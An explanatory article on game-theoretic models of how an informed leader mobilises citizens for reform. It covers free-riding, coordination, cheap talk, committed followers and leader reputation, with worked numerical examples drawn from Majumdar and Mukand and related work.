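# How an informed leader can mobilise a population for reform: signalling, credibility and collective action

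## Why people who want reform may still not act

Mobilisation for reform means that a leader gets a population to act together to change an existing arrangement, such as a system of government or a trade policy. Economists and political scientists study it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the case considered here, the leader knows whether reform can succeed and who would gain from it, but the citizens who would have to carry it out do not.

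On 6 April 1930 Mohandas Gandhi picked up a lump of natural salt at Dandi, on India's west coast, defying the British monopoly on collecting it. Within days millions of Indians did the same. Participation in such movements is typically voluntary (Majumdar and Mukand 2008, *The Leader as Catalyst*), so each person had to decide whether to join.

Suppose a village of 100 people buys water from a canal owner who overcharges. If at least 40 villagers refuse to pay on the same day, the owner has to lower the price. If fewer refuse, the price stays the same. A villager loses 1 by refusing, counting the trouble the owner can make, and gains 3 if the price falls. Even if nearly everyone in the village wants the lower price, the owner may still collect full payment.

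### Four reasons for staying out

Villagers may doubt that reform can succeed at all. If the governor's soldiers back the owner, even 100 refusals would fail and everyone who refused would suffer. Majumdar and Mukand assume that an attempt under such conditions brings a very large loss, and without further information, the risk of that loss is enough to stop people from acting.

People who want reform may also doubt that they will gain from it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed how this doubt can defeat a reform that most people would welcome afterwards. In their example, a reform needs the votes of 51 out of 100 people. Forty work in trades that will certainly gain. The other 60 work in trades that will shrink; 20 of them will move to better work and gain, and 40 will lose. Each winner gains 0.2 and each loser loses 0.2. A fully informed electorate would pass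 the reform by 60 votes to 40. But the 60 people in shrinking trades do not know which 20 of them will gain. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two-in-three chance of losing 0.2, an expected loss of about 0.067, so all 60 vote no. Nobody in the example is irrational or afraid of risk, and everybody knows that the reform would benefit a majority.

The same uncertainty can also lead people to vote for a reform that most of them will regret. Suppose only 10 people are certain to gain, and of the remaining 90, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each. Not knowing which group they will be in, the 90 expect a small gain of 0.015 each and vote for the reform. Fernandez and Rodrik still found a bias towards the status quo, because people learn who wins and who loses only if a reform is tried. Voters can therefore repeal a reform they adopted by mistake, but one they wrongly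 rejected stays rejected. They cited the trade liberalisations of Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, which authoritarian governments imposed against the wishes of business and which business later defended. All these reforms lasted, so they illustrate the argument better than they test it. A later comment on the article, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), uses the same trade model to argue that uncertainty can help a reform survive, because once it is in force, people move into the activities that benefit and then vote to keep it.

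A villager who is sure on both counts may still doubt that enough neighbours will join in. If she expects only ten others to refuse, she loses 1 by refusing and gains nothing. This is a coordination problem, meaning that taking part is worthwhile only if enough others do too.

Free-riding is a different problem, because a villager stays out even when she expects the reform to go through. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, made the general argument. He defined a public good as one that a group cannot feasibly withhold from any member once some member has it, and he pointed out that any goal a group shares is a public good for that group. His example is an industry with many small producers who would all profit from a tariff but need to fund a lobby to win it. One producer's dues are too small to affect the result, and the tariff would raise the price every producer receives,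 whether or not they paid. So a self-interested producer keeps the money, even if every producer firmly believes the tariff would be good for them.

He made exceptions for small groups, for coercion, and for separate rewards that go only to those who contribute. The exception for small groups is an old idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume, who wrote that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him. A thousand people cannot, he added, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the rest.

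Olson argued that in a large group nobody notices one missing contributor, so people have no reason to fear that others will drop out if they do. To critics who thought he had neglected loyalty and ideology, he replied that no major modern state has managed to fund itself through voluntary payments, despite its citizens' patriotism. That is good evidence about paying every year for life, but weaker evidence about joining a march once. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's claim became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In that strict form it is too strong, since a good deal of collective action takes place in large groups. The explanations in the Stanford Encyclopedia include incentives that make contributing worthwhile and motives other than self-interest.

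### Free-riding and coordination in one table

Whether the village has a coordination problem or a free-rider problem depends on who gets the cheaper water. The table gives one villager's payoff, first if the owner lowers the price only for those who refused, then if he lowers it for everybody.

| How many of the other 99 refuse | Refusers gain: take part | Refusers gain: stay out | All gain: take part | All gain: stay out |
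|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 or fewer | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| exactly 39 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 or more | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The two halves differ only in the bottom-right cell. When only refusers gain, the villager should do whatever she expects the others to do. This case has two equilibria, which are sets of strategies and beliefs where nobody gains by changing their own strategy and the beliefs fit what the others do. Everyone refuses in one equilibrium and everyone pays in the other, because each villager correctly expects the rest to pay and would only hurt herself by refusing alone.

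When everyone shares the gain, a villager benefits from refusing only if exactly 39 others refuse. Suppose each of the other 99 independently refuses with a probability of 40 per cent. The chance that exactly 39 of them refuse is then about 8 per cent, so her expected benefit from refusing is 0.08 × 3, or 0.24. This is less than the 1 she would lose by refusing, so she stays out. Many reforms have no sharp threshold, which makes the incentive to stay out even stronger. If every refusal lowered the price for everybody by an amount worth 0.05 to each villager, all 100 refusing would leave each with 5 − 1 = 4. Yet each would be 0.95 better off staying out, whatever the others did.

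A known threshold can give people a reason to take part. Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*, analysed games in which a good appears only if enough people contribute, and found an equilibrium in which exactly the number needed contribute. If the village plan needs 40 people, each person who knows that the other 39 are coming has good reason to come, because the plan fails otherwise. McBride (2003) notes that inefficient equilibria can exist alongside the efficient one. In a one-shot experiment reported in *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (Rauchdobler, Sausgruber and Tyran, 2010), people often failed to coordinate, and thresholds that the experimenters imposed were ineffective at best.

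### What a leader's words could change

A leader who knows the facts can remove the doubt about success by reporting them, provided people believe the report. The doubt about who will gain is harder to remove. In Fernandez and Rodrik's example, the voters already know how many will win and lose, so a leader who knows only the totals can tell them nothing new. A leader who could tell each of the 60 whether they would gain or lose would turn 20 of them into supporters, and the reform would pass. Promising to compensate the losers is a weaker remedy, because the majority may have an incentive to break the promise after the reform.

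Talk helps most when people hold back because they are unsure whether others will act. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, compare two people choosing a restaurant with two people choosing how hard to work on a joint project. "I'm off to Eatery 2" is believable because a speaker who expects to be believed wants to go there. "I will put in high effort" is not believable if each person does better by slacking whatever the other does.

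The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a case that falls between these. Two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they split up, the stag hunter gets 0 and the rabbit hunter 8. Each wants the other to hunt stag even when planning to hunt rabbits, so Aumann concluded that announcing a stag hunt proves nothing. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. The same problem arises in the village when everybody gets cheaper water, because someone who plans to stay at home then benefits from urging the others to go out. It doesn't arise when only refusers gain, because the person at home gets 0 either way.

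Information alone does not stop free-riding, since Olson's argument applies even when everyone knows the goal is worth having. More knowledge can even reduce participation. McBride predicts that slightly more uncertainty about how many participants are needed for success raises participation when the benefits of success are large and lowers it when they are small.

### How listeners learn from a call

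So far the villagers have simply believed the leader or not. Game theorists treat belief as a calculation, using Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a claim after a piece of evidence. Suppose the villagers know that a refusal can work but are unsure whether the cheaper water would reach all who refuse or only the large farms at the head of the canal. Before hearing anything, they put the chance of the broad gain at 30 per cent. They think the leader would call for a refusal every time the gain is broad, and one time in five when it is narrow. In 100 such situations the leader would call 30 times with a broad gain and 14 times with a narrow one. After a call, the probability of a broad gain is therefore

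30 / (30 + 14) ≈ 68 per cent.

How much a call changes the villagers' beliefs depends on whether the leader would also have called if the gain were narrow. A call from a leader who always calls leaves their estimate of the chance of a broad gain at 30 per cent, while a call from one who never calls when the gain is narrow raises it to 100 per cent. The first case is known as pooling, in which the informed person sends the same signal whatever the facts, and the second as separating, in which different facts produce different signals (Sobel, 2007, *Signaling Games*).

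A speech in the village square is cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin define as messages that are costless, bind nobody and cannot be verified. A costly signal is an act that conveys information because someone with different information or motives would not benefit from imitating it. In Sobel's standard example, from the economist Michael Spence, an able worker gets a degree that a less able worker would find too hard to be worth the wage. In the village, a leader might send a costly signal by refusing to pay a week before anyone else does so, putting their own fields at risk.

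Cheap talk can always fail. If the villagers ignore speeches, the leader has no reason to make them informative, so the villagers are right to ignore them. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium" of this kind. In a simple game where the speaker wants the same action from the listeners whatever the facts, there is no better equilibrium.

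A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A hundred private letters could tell every villager the date of the refusal, but each would still wonder who else had received one. If the date is announced in the square, the villagers also see that the others have heard it. The philosopher David Lewis published the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. The accompanying *Notes to Common Knowledge* add that a public announcement creates common knowledge only if it is true, and otherwise creates at most a common belief.

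### The question stated exactly

Majumdar and Mukand's model has three possible states. In the hopeless state (B), reform cannot succeed. In the narrow-gain state (G0), it can succeed but benefits only an elite. In the broad-gain state (G1), it benefits everyone who takes part. The leader can learn which state holds, but citizens know only how likely each state is. Every citizen also has a personal cost of taking part.

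Citizens know who the leader is but may not know what the leader wants. A congruent leader wants reform only when the majority would gain from it, while a self-interested leader also wants it in the narrow-gain state. Neither can use coercion, Olson's remedy, so the leader can only issue a call or set an example.

Free-riding plays a small part in this model because Majumdar and Mukand assume that success brings participants something extra, such as status, satisfaction or better access to jobs and goods. Olson allowed for separate rewards of this kind. Benefits that everyone receives whether or not they take part do not affect a citizen's choice between joining and staying home. The remaining question is how many citizens will answer a call, given what they can infer from it about the state of the world, the leader's motives and one another.

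## How a trusted leader's call raises participation

Majumdar and Mukand first solve the simplest case, in which everybody knows the leader is congruent, so nobody suspects that the call serves an elite. After the call, citizens know whether reform can succeed and who will gain from it. Many who believe the call still stay at home, because the chance of success depends on how many others take part.

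### The order of moves

The hopeless state has probability 1 − α, the narrow-gain state α(1 − a) and the broad-gain state αa. So α is the chance that reform can succeed at all, and a is the chance that, if it can, everyone who takes part will gain. With α = 0.8 and a = 0.625 (an illustration, not an estimate), the three probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Events then run as follows:

1. Each citizen decides how much to invest in becoming a committed follower.
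2. Chance fixes the state, and the leader, who does not yet know it, decides how hard to search for information about it.
3. A leader who discovers the broad-gain state issues a call, which reaches a share τ of the citizens.
4. Citizens learn their own costs of taking part, and those who heard the call decide whether to act.

If a share m of all citizens acts, reform succeeds with probability p·m in either of the two states where success is possible. Because p is below 1, reform can fail even if everyone acts. In the broad-gain state, each participant gains G if reform succeeds, and non-participants gain nothing. Each participant bears a cost whether or not reform succeeds. This cost is zero for committed followers, who make up a share y of the population. For everyone else, it is equally likely to take any value between 0 and a maximum cH.

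A congruent leader calls only after learning that the state is broad-gain, because an attempt in the hopeless state would hurt the leader as badly as anyone. In the example, a call raises the probability a citizen assigns to the broad-gain state from 0.5 to 1, even though the leader gives up nothing to send it. Citizens who don't hear the call stay at home because they can't rule out the hopeless state.

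### The participation cutoff

If a citizen has heard the call and expects a share m of the population to act, acting gives her G with probability p·m. Her expected benefit is therefore pGm, and she acts if her cost is no higher than the participation cutoff c* = pGm.

Turnout in turn depends on the cutoff. Among those who hear the call, the committed share y always goes. Of the remaining 1 − y, the fraction with costs below the cutoff is c*/cH. Total turnout is

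m = τ[y + (1 − y)c*/cH].

In equilibrium people expect the turnout that actually occurs. Putting this expression for m into c* = pGm gives

c* = pτG[y + (1 − y)c*/cH].

The cutoff stands on both sides because each citizen's willingness to act depends on everybody else's.

Let p = 0.8, τ = 0.6, G = 10, cH = 6 and y = 0.2. Then pτG = 4.8, and the equation becomes c* = 0.96 + 0.64c*, so c* is 2.67. Of every 100 citizens, 60 hear the call. Twelve of them are committed and act. About 44 per cent of the other 48 have costs below 2.67, so about 21 of them act too. In total, a third of all citizens act, and reform succeeds with probability 0.27. The other 27 who heard the call stay at home, although they know that reform is possible and that they would share in the gains.

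| Committed share (y) | Cutoff (c*) | Citizens who act | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 0.2 | 2.67 | 33% | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 3.69 | 46% | 0.37 |

Doubling the committed core from 20 to 40 per cent adds 13 participants per 100 citizens. Twelve more of those who hear the call are committed followers, but about five of them would have taken part anyway, so the direct gain is about seven. The other six are uncommitted citizens with costs between 2.67 and 3.69, who now think success is likely enough to justify taking part.

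Reaching more people has an even larger effect. If the call reaches 70 per cent of citizens instead of 60, with the core still at 20 per cent, the cutoff rises to 4.42 and turnout increases from 33 to 55 per cent. Turnout rises by more than the call's reach because everyone who hears the call also expects more of the others to have heard it.

Without a core of committed followers, nobody takes part. Suppose citizens expect everyone with a cost up to 3 to answer the call. Half of those who hear it, or 30 per cent of the population, would then take part. Reform would succeed with probability 0.24, and taking part would be worth 2.4, so people with costs between 2.4 and 3 would stay at home. That would cut turnout to 24 per cent and the value of taking part to 1.92, which would deter still more people, until turnout fell to zero. A committed core of 20 per cent prevents this. If only the committed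 followers took part, joining them would be worth 0.96. Everyone with a cost below that therefore joins, and their presence brings in others until the cutoff reaches 2.67.

Majumdar and Mukand conclude that a movement has no chance without a committed core. This assumes that pτG is smaller than cH, meaning that some citizens' costs are so high that they would stay away even if everyone else who heard the call took part. If the highest cost is 4 instead of 6, the assumption fails. When everyone who hears the call acts, success has probability 0.48 and taking part is worth 4.8, which is more than it costs anyone. Full turnout among the listeners then sustains itself without any committed followers. A committed core is therefore essential for an armed rising or a long strike, where many people face heavy costs, but perhaps not for a low-cost act such as wearing a ribbon.

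### Where the committed core comes from

So far the size of the core has been fixed. In the full model, citizens choose it based on how hard they expect the leader to work.

The leader can learn the state with probability i by spending li²/2 on the search. The number l measures how costly searching is, so an able leader has a low l. If success in the broad-gain state is worth L to the leader, the best choice is

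i = αa·pm·L / l.

A leader who expects a poor response hardly searches, since there is little use in finding an opportunity that nobody will take.

Before the call comes, a citizen can invest ky²/2 to have a probability y of being committed, which means she faces no cost of taking part. In a revolution, she might prepare by joining a party, training or giving up other work. When everyone invests the same amount, y is also the share of the population that ends up committed. In the 2010 version of the paper, Majumdar and Mukand show that the same equations hold if people differ in what commitment costs them and each commits either fully or not at all, which is closer to how people join parties.

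Commitment is valuable because it removes the cost of answering. With a cutoff of 2.67, a committed follower who hears the call expects to gain 2.67. An uncommitted citizen goes only 44 per cent of the time and then pays 1.33 on average, so she expects to gain 0.59. The difference is 2.07, or in general c* − c*²/(2cH). A citizen benefits from it only if the state is the broad-gain one, the leader discovers this and the call reaches her, which together have probability αa·i·τ. She therefore invests up to the point where

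ky = αa·i·τ[c* − c*²/(2cH)].

These choices reinforce one another. A larger core raises turnout, higher turnout makes the leader search harder, and both make commitment more attractive.

This example uses the earlier values along with αa = 0.5, L = 2, l = 1 and k = 0.71. The table shows the size of the core that citizens would choose to form for each size they might all expect.

| Core that citizens expect | Resulting cutoff | Core that they then form |
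|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 7% | 1.31 | 6.5% |
| 10% | 1.71 | 10.6% |
| 35% | 3.50 | 36.7% |
| 45% | 3.86 | 42.7% |

An equilibrium is a size at which the two agree. There are three. In the first, nobody commits, the leader does not search and nothing happens. In the second, about 8 per cent of citizens commit, 19 per cent answer a call and the probability of success is 0.15. In the third, about 40 per cent commit, 46 per cent answer a call and the probability of success is 0.37.

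The equilibrium at 8 per cent is unstable and acts as a tipping point. If citizens expect slightly more than 8 per cent to commit, they form a core larger than they expected, and if they then revise their expectations upwards, the core keeps growing towards 40 per cent. If they expect slightly less, it shrinks towards zero. Small departures from the other two equilibria correct themselves. The model has only one round of play, so this growth and shrinkage take place in people's expectations.

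Reform is unlikely even in the best of the three equilibria. Once the leader has called, the chance of success is 0.37. At that level of support, the leader also discovers the state with probability 0.37. Before anyone knows anything, the chance of reform is therefore 0.5 × 0.37 × 0.37, or about 7 per cent.

### Why a slightly better leader can make a large difference

The two equilibria with action do not always exist. According to Proposition 2 in the paper, inaction is the only equilibrium if

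(αa)²LτcH / (3√3·lkG) < 1/(pGτ) − 1/cH.

If the left side is larger, both equilibria with action appear alongside inaction. (A later passage in the paper has the condition backwards, with no movement starting when the inequality fails. The proof agrees with the proposition.)

In the example, the left side is 0.0488 and the right side is 0.0417, so a movement is possible. The left side falls as the leader's search cost l rises. At l = 1.17 it is still just large enough, and a call succeeds with probability 0.26 in the better equilibrium, but at l = 1.18 it is too small and the probability is zero. A difference in ability of less than 1 per cent between two leaders can therefore determine whether a movement is possible.

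The jump occurs because the core cannot shrink gradually to nothing. As the leader's ability falls, the stable core shrinks from 40 per cent and the tipping point rises from 8 per cent, until they meet at about 18 per cent. If ability falls further, no core of any size makes enough citizens willing to commit to it. Majumdar and Mukand take this as support for a view they associate with Max Weber, that individual leaders matter only under the right conditions.

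Public optimism is one of those conditions, and it enters the formula squared because it affects both the leader's search and the citizens' commitment. If everyone puts the chance of the broad-gain state at 40 per cent instead of 50, the highest l at which a leader can start a movement falls from 1.17 to 0.75. Another condition is k, which measures what a citizen gives up to become a committed follower. Majumdar and Mukand argue in the 2010 version that an economic crisis lowers k, since people then give up less by devoting themselves to a cause. A leader who seems to have risen to a crisis may therefore simply have found it easier to recruit followers. If k fell from 0.71 to 0.55, a leader with l as high as 1.51 could start a movement.

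Passing the threshold makes a movement possible but doesn't guarantee it, since citizens may still expect inaction and be right. The sudden rise in the paper's graph of success against ability also depends on the assumption that people settle on the best available equilibrium.

### Perceived and actual ability

Citizens commit before the leader searches, so they have to rely on what they believe about the leader's ability, l. Majumdar and Mukand show that when citizens do not know l and have only a range of possible values in mind, the threshold depends on the average value of 1/l they expect, not on the true l.

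In the example, that average has to be at least 0.85. If it is 1, 40 per cent of citizens commit and a call succeeds with probability 0.37. This probability doesn't depend on the leader's real ability, because after a call citizens know the state and no longer care how hard it was to discover. Real ability determines how often the leader makes a call. A leader with l = 0.8 discovers the state with probability 0.46, and one with l = 2 does so with probability 0.18.

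Suppose a leader's true l is 0.8, but the public expects an average 1/l of only 0.8. Nobody commits, so the leader has no reason to search and their talent goes unused. This is why a new leader gains so much from a record made elsewhere, such as the one Gandhi brought back from South Africa.

If citizens and the leader disagree about α, the prospects for reform, the condition contains the product of the leader's estimate and the citizens' average estimate. So if either the leader or the public is convinced that nothing can be done, the other's hope cannot make up for it.

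### How much the first participants matter

All these results assume that the chance of success is proportional to turnout. Majumdar and Mukand use the more general form p·m^θ/θ, where θ is the complementarity parameter, which reduces to p·m when θ = 1. Each additional participant adds more to the chance of success than the one before if θ is above 1, and less if it is below 1.

The threshold exists only when θ is 1 or higher. When θ is below 1, there is always an equilibrium with some chance of success, and a slightly better leader is only slightly more likely to succeed.

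Participation no longer requires a committed core either. Take θ = ½ and p = 0.3, with no committed followers and the other values as in the first example. If everyone with a cost up to 3.6 answers the call, 36 per cent of citizens act. The probability of success is then 2 × 0.3 × √0.36 = 0.36, so taking part is worth exactly 3.6. Inaction is still an equilibrium, but a fragile one, since even a handful of participants would give others a good reason to join.

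Whether a movement faces a threshold therefore depends on what it is trying to do. The village that needed 40 refusals before the canal owner gave way resembles a movement with a high θ, because the first ten refusals achieve nothing. A petition that gains attention with its first few hundred signatures is closer to one with a low θ. Nobody can determine a movement's θ in advance, so the threshold result is of limited use for prediction.

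### The assumption that only participants gain

Free-riding does not arise in the model, because success rewards only those who took part. Morris and Shadmehr (2023), in *Inspiring Regime Change*, observe that formal models of protest and revolution generally make this assumption without examining where the reward comes from. They base the reward on what the political scientist Elisabeth Wood called "pleasure in agency", the pride people take in having helped to bring about a change they wanted. Insurgents whom Wood interviewed in El Salvador repeatedly claimed the changes there as their own work. People can feel this pride without having made the decisive difference, so it is not undermined by Olson's objection that one contributor in a large group hardly matters. They feel it only if their side wins, so the model multiplies the reward by the chance of success. Morris and Shadmehr note that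 recruitment to the American revolutionary army improved after the victory at Trenton, when people who had thought the cause lost changed their minds.

Material rewards can also motivate people to take part. In some civil wars, including Sierra Leone's, they were a key reason many people joined the rebels. Psychological rewards are a more plausible explanation for mass protest, since hundreds of thousands of marchers cannot all expect a payment or a post. But much of the evidence comes from people who took part. Their pride shows that the psychological reward exists, but not how many people stayed at home even though they would have felt the same pride if they had joined.

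Morris and Shadmehr also offer a different explanation of the committed core. In their model, citizens choose how much to contribute, and the leader decides how much honour to attach to each level of effort. Citizens have different private information, so some are more hopeful of success than others. Suppose the full reward is worth 1, each unit of effort reduces a citizen's payoff by 1, and citizens' estimates of the chance of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the leader reserves the honour for those who contribute at least 0.5, the more hopeful half of citizens do so, and the total is 0.25. Asking for 0.2 brings in 80 per cent of citizens and asking for 0.8 brings in 20 per cent, but either way the total is only 0.16. The leader therefore does best by asking for 0.5, even though half the population then contributes nothing. Those who do contribute form a vanguard, distinguished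 by their optimism rather than by any earlier investment in making participation less burdensome.

### The assumption that a crowd attracts a crowd

Every result so far depends on people being more willing to act when they expect others to. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in Hong Kong in *Protests as strategic games*. They asked university students whether they planned to attend an upcoming protest and how many others they expected to go. The day before the protest, they gave some of the students, chosen at random, truthful information about other people's plans. Students who raised their estimate of the turnout became less likely to attend, and those who lowered it became more likely to.

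This is the opposite of what the model assumes. If it held generally, doubling the core would not draw in six more uncommitted citizens per 100, and some of those already willing to come would stay away and rely on the core. The experiment is strong evidence, because the information was assigned at random and the researchers rewarded accurate answers. But its subjects were students, and the protest was part of a movement already under way. Someone deciding whether to join an established movement may reasonably think it will succeed without her. The experiment did not cover the different situation of a first call, which might bring out nobody at all.

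### The assumption that acting in the hopeless state is disastrous

The loss that Majumdar and Mukand attach to acting in the hopeless state does not have to be very large to keep uninformed citizens at home. Suppose that everybody acted without information, with the probabilities used above. The broad-gain state would hold half the time and taking part would then be worth 8, an average gain of 4. The hopeless state has probability 0.2, so a loss there of more than 20 would outweigh that gain even for citizens with no other costs. A loss of about that size, twice the prize, is plausible where a failed revolt means prison.

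The same loss makes turnout very sensitive to the chance that the leader is mistaken. In the model the leader learns either the exact state or nothing, and so never calls in error. Suppose instead that after a call there is still a 2 per cent chance that the state is hopeless, with a loss of 20. In the baseline case the cutoff falls from 2.67 to 1.45 and turnout from 33 to 24 per cent. At 5 per cent even the committed followers expect to lose by going, so nobody comes, even if people are entirely sure of the leader's good intentions.

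### The equilibrium in which nothing happens

Inaction remains an equilibrium of the basic model, however able the leader and however favourable the conditions, because nobody commits if nobody expects others to. The model therefore explains when a movement can start, but not why one starts in one place and not in another with the same conditions.

In the 2010 version, Majumdar and Mukand examine what happens if a few people follow the leader unconditionally, for reasons of ideology or temperament. These few always give others some reason to join, so total inaction is no longer an equilibrium. The worst outcome is a small movement with a small chance of success. The leader's ability still has a sudden effect. In the example, where 2 per cent of citizens follow unconditionally, a weak leader with l = 2 has only a 0.06 probability of success after a call. For a more able leader with l = 1,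 the probability is 0.38, and the small movement is no longer an equilibrium. If the leader is able enough, a group far too small to achieve anything by itself can therefore rule out the bad outcome.

Private information can also remove the ambiguity. Morris and Shadmehr give each citizen a slightly different impression of how strong the regime is, and find essentially one equilibrium, in which more hopeful citizens do more. Their argument requires that the regime could be so weak that it would fall without any effort. A citizen who is nearly sure that the regime is this weak acts whatever she expects of others, and her neighbours, knowing this, have a reason to act too. Majumdar and Mukand deliberately exclude any case in which acting is worthwhile regardless of what others do, and argue that this suits mass movements. They are probably right about regimes that only a crowd can bring down.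 Against such a regime, even a fully trusted leader has to persuade citizens that others will join in.

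## What a call reveals about the leader's motives

Citizens who fully trust a leader still have to guess how many others will come. Citizens who do not must also work out whom the reform would serve. Majumdar and Mukand give the example of a Shiite leader calling for the overthrow of Saddam Hussein in Iraq, which a Sunni might view quite differently from a Shiite. They therefore extend their model to a leader who may be self-interested. (*Leadership and Institutional Reforms* (2021), a Congolese application of the model, reserves the word "leader" for the congruent kind.)

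In the 2010 version, Majumdar and Mukand describe how a narrow-gain state can arise when a mass movement challenges a landed elite. If the elite is weak, the movement can take both the government and the land from it. If the elite is somewhat stronger, it may give up the government but keep its estates and, through them, much of its influence. The movement's leader runs the country in both cases, but most of those who marched gain little in the second case. A leader can judge better than a villager how strong the elite is at a given moment.

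### Belief after a call

Let λ be the leader's reputation, which is the probability citizens assign, before any call, to the leader being congruent. As before, a is the chance that a feasible reform is broad-gain. The examples in this section mostly use a = 0.3 instead of 0.625, because motives matter more when most feasible reforms would serve only an elite.

Neither kind of leader calls in the hopeless state, so citizens who hear a call know that reform can succeed. To find out how likely it is to benefit them, take 100 feasible opportunities that the leader has discovered, with λ = 0.5. Thirty are broad-gain, and the leader calls in all of them. Seventy are narrow-gain, and the leader calls only if self-interested, which is the case in 35 of them. That makes 65 calls, of which 30 are for a broad-gain reform, so citizens who hear one should put the chance of a broad gain at 46 per cent.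 The general formula, with â for the belief after a call, is

â = a / (a + (1 − λ)(1 − a)).

The leader cannot raise this figure by adding that the reform is for everyone because, as Majumdar and Mukand note, a self-interested leader would say the same when the gains are narrow.

A more elaborate message can carry information if the leader has to give something up to send it. In *Radicalism in Mass Movements* (Chen and Suen, 2021), citizens are unsure how bad things are and judge this from the scale of the reform the leader proposes. They know that a radical leader has reason to exaggerate, so the leader has to propose something even more radical to be believed, which lowers the movement's chances of success. *Revolutionary leaders and the punishment of critics* (Sander, 2024) considers leaders who demonstrate their convictions by provoking the regime into punishing them.

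After a plain call, the expected benefit of taking part is âpGm instead of pGm, so the participation cutoff becomes

c* = âpτG[y + (1 − y)c*/cH].

With the baseline numbers from the trusted-leader case (pτG = 4.8, cH = 6 and a committed core of 20 per cent), c* = 0.96â/(1 − 0.64â). The cutoff is 0.36, 0.63 and 2.67 for λ = 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The corresponding probabilities that reform succeeds after a call in the broad-gain state are 0.12, 0.14 and 0.27.

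A good reputation helps mostly when citizens are almost certain that the leader is not self-interested. Raising λ from 0, where citizens know the leader is self-interested, to 0.5 adds less than two percentage points to the chance of success. At λ = 0.9 the probability is still only 0.20. Narrow opportunities outnumber broad ones by seven to three, so even a small chance that the leader is self-interested means many false calls. Turnout also encourages further turnout, and this effect is strongest when belief is already high.

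When everyone knows the leader is self-interested, 15 of every 100 citizens still answer the call. Twelve of them are committed followers, who lose nothing if the call turns out to be false.

### What happens to the leader's reputation

A call also changes what citizens think of the person who made it. Of the 65 calls in the example, congruent leaders made 15 and self-interested leaders made 50. Citizens who put the chance of congruence at 0.5 before the call should put it at 15/65, or 0.23, afterwards. In general,

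P(congruent | call) = λa / (λa + 1 − λ).

A call lowers citizens' belief that the leader is congruent below its prior level, λ, whenever they have any doubt about the leader and some opportunities are narrow. This is because a self-interested leader calls at every feasible opportunity, while a congruent leader calls only at the broad ones. A congruent leader who announces a real opportunity therefore loses reputation just when the movement most needs people to trust the leader.

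Silence has the opposite effect, making citizens more confident that the leader is congruent. Suppose that either kind of leader learns the state half the time, and that reform is feasible with probability 0.8. A congruent leader then calls in 12 per cent of cases and a self-interested one in 40 per cent. If no call comes, the probability that citizens assign to congruence rises from 0.5 to 0.59. It would rise to 0.79 if they were sure that the leader knew the state, but only to 0.51 if the leader learned it one time in ten, because a silent leader would then probably have nothing to report.

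Majumdar and Mukand do not track the leader's reputation after the call, but their assumptions and Bayes' rule determine how it changes. If the attempt fails, citizens learn nothing more and reputation stays at 0.23, because the same people turn out in both feasible states and failure is equally likely in each. If reform succeeds and only the elite gains, reputation falls to zero. If reform succeeds and every participant gains, it returns to its starting value of 0.5, which is the best a congruent leader can hope for from calling. It goes no higher because a self-interested leader would also have made that call.

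Results are weaker evidence of a leader's motives when other people can alter a reform before it takes effect. *The Unelected Hand* (2024) models elections in which voters see the policy that comes into force but not the politician's original proposal, which a bureaucrat may have changed. If, for example, officials captured one in five broad-gain reforms for the elite, a narrow result would leave the leader's reputation at 0.07 instead of zero.

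Success is stronger evidence of a leader's motives when it depends on the leader's own work. *Motivating Careerists* (Liu 2020) models an official who privately knows whether a reform is good, decides whether to attempt it, and then chooses how hard to work on it. A congruent official cares about success as well as about keeping the job, and so works harder and succeeds more often. If congruent officials succeeded with 70 per cent of good reforms and the others with 50 per cent, a success would raise the estimated probability that an official is congruent from 0.5 to 0.58, and a failure would lower it to 0.38. A mass movement probably falls between the two models, since its leader keeps working after the call but others do most of the work.

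Liu's untrustworthy official also has the opposite bias, preferring the status quo to any reform, so inaction no longer counts in an official's favour. In the equilibrium where superiors judge by results, they dismiss even an official who was right to leave a bad reform alone, because rewarding inaction would let untrustworthy ones keep their posts by doing nothing. Citizens therefore need some idea of what an untrustworthy leader would want before they can learn anything from a leader's silence.

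### Leaders who want to stay trusted

Majumdar and Mukand's leader cares only about whether reform succeeds. A leader who expects to need followers again would also care about reputation. Morris (2001) analysed this problem in *Political Correctness* for an adviser who wants the same thing as the person she advises but might look biased. This risk gives her a reason to lie, and if she cares enough about her reputation, she conveys no information. Morris's biased adviser always wants the highest possible action, much as a self-interested leader wants people to act whenever reform is feasible.

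The same concern restrains self-interested leaders, and in the example a weaker concern is enough to stop them from calling than to stop congruent leaders. Suppose success is worth 2 to either kind of leader, and each also values their final reputation at V times the probability citizens assign to their being congruent. Calling brings an expected benefit of 0.27 from the reform itself. A self-interested leader with a narrow opportunity expects calling to leave their reputation 0.40 lower than staying silent would, so calling stops being worthwhile once V passes 0.69. A congruent leader with a broad opportunity expects a loss of 0.33, so calling remains worthwhile until V reaches 0.83. The thresholds differ because success would reveal who gained, which would hurt the self-interested leader's reputation and help the congruent leader's. If nobody found out who had gained, calling would stop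 being worthwhile for both at 0.75.

A moderate concern for reputation can help a movement by discouraging self-interested leaders from making false calls, provided that people eventually learn who gained from the reform. As false calls become rarer, each remaining call becomes more believable and does less damage to an honest caller's reputation.

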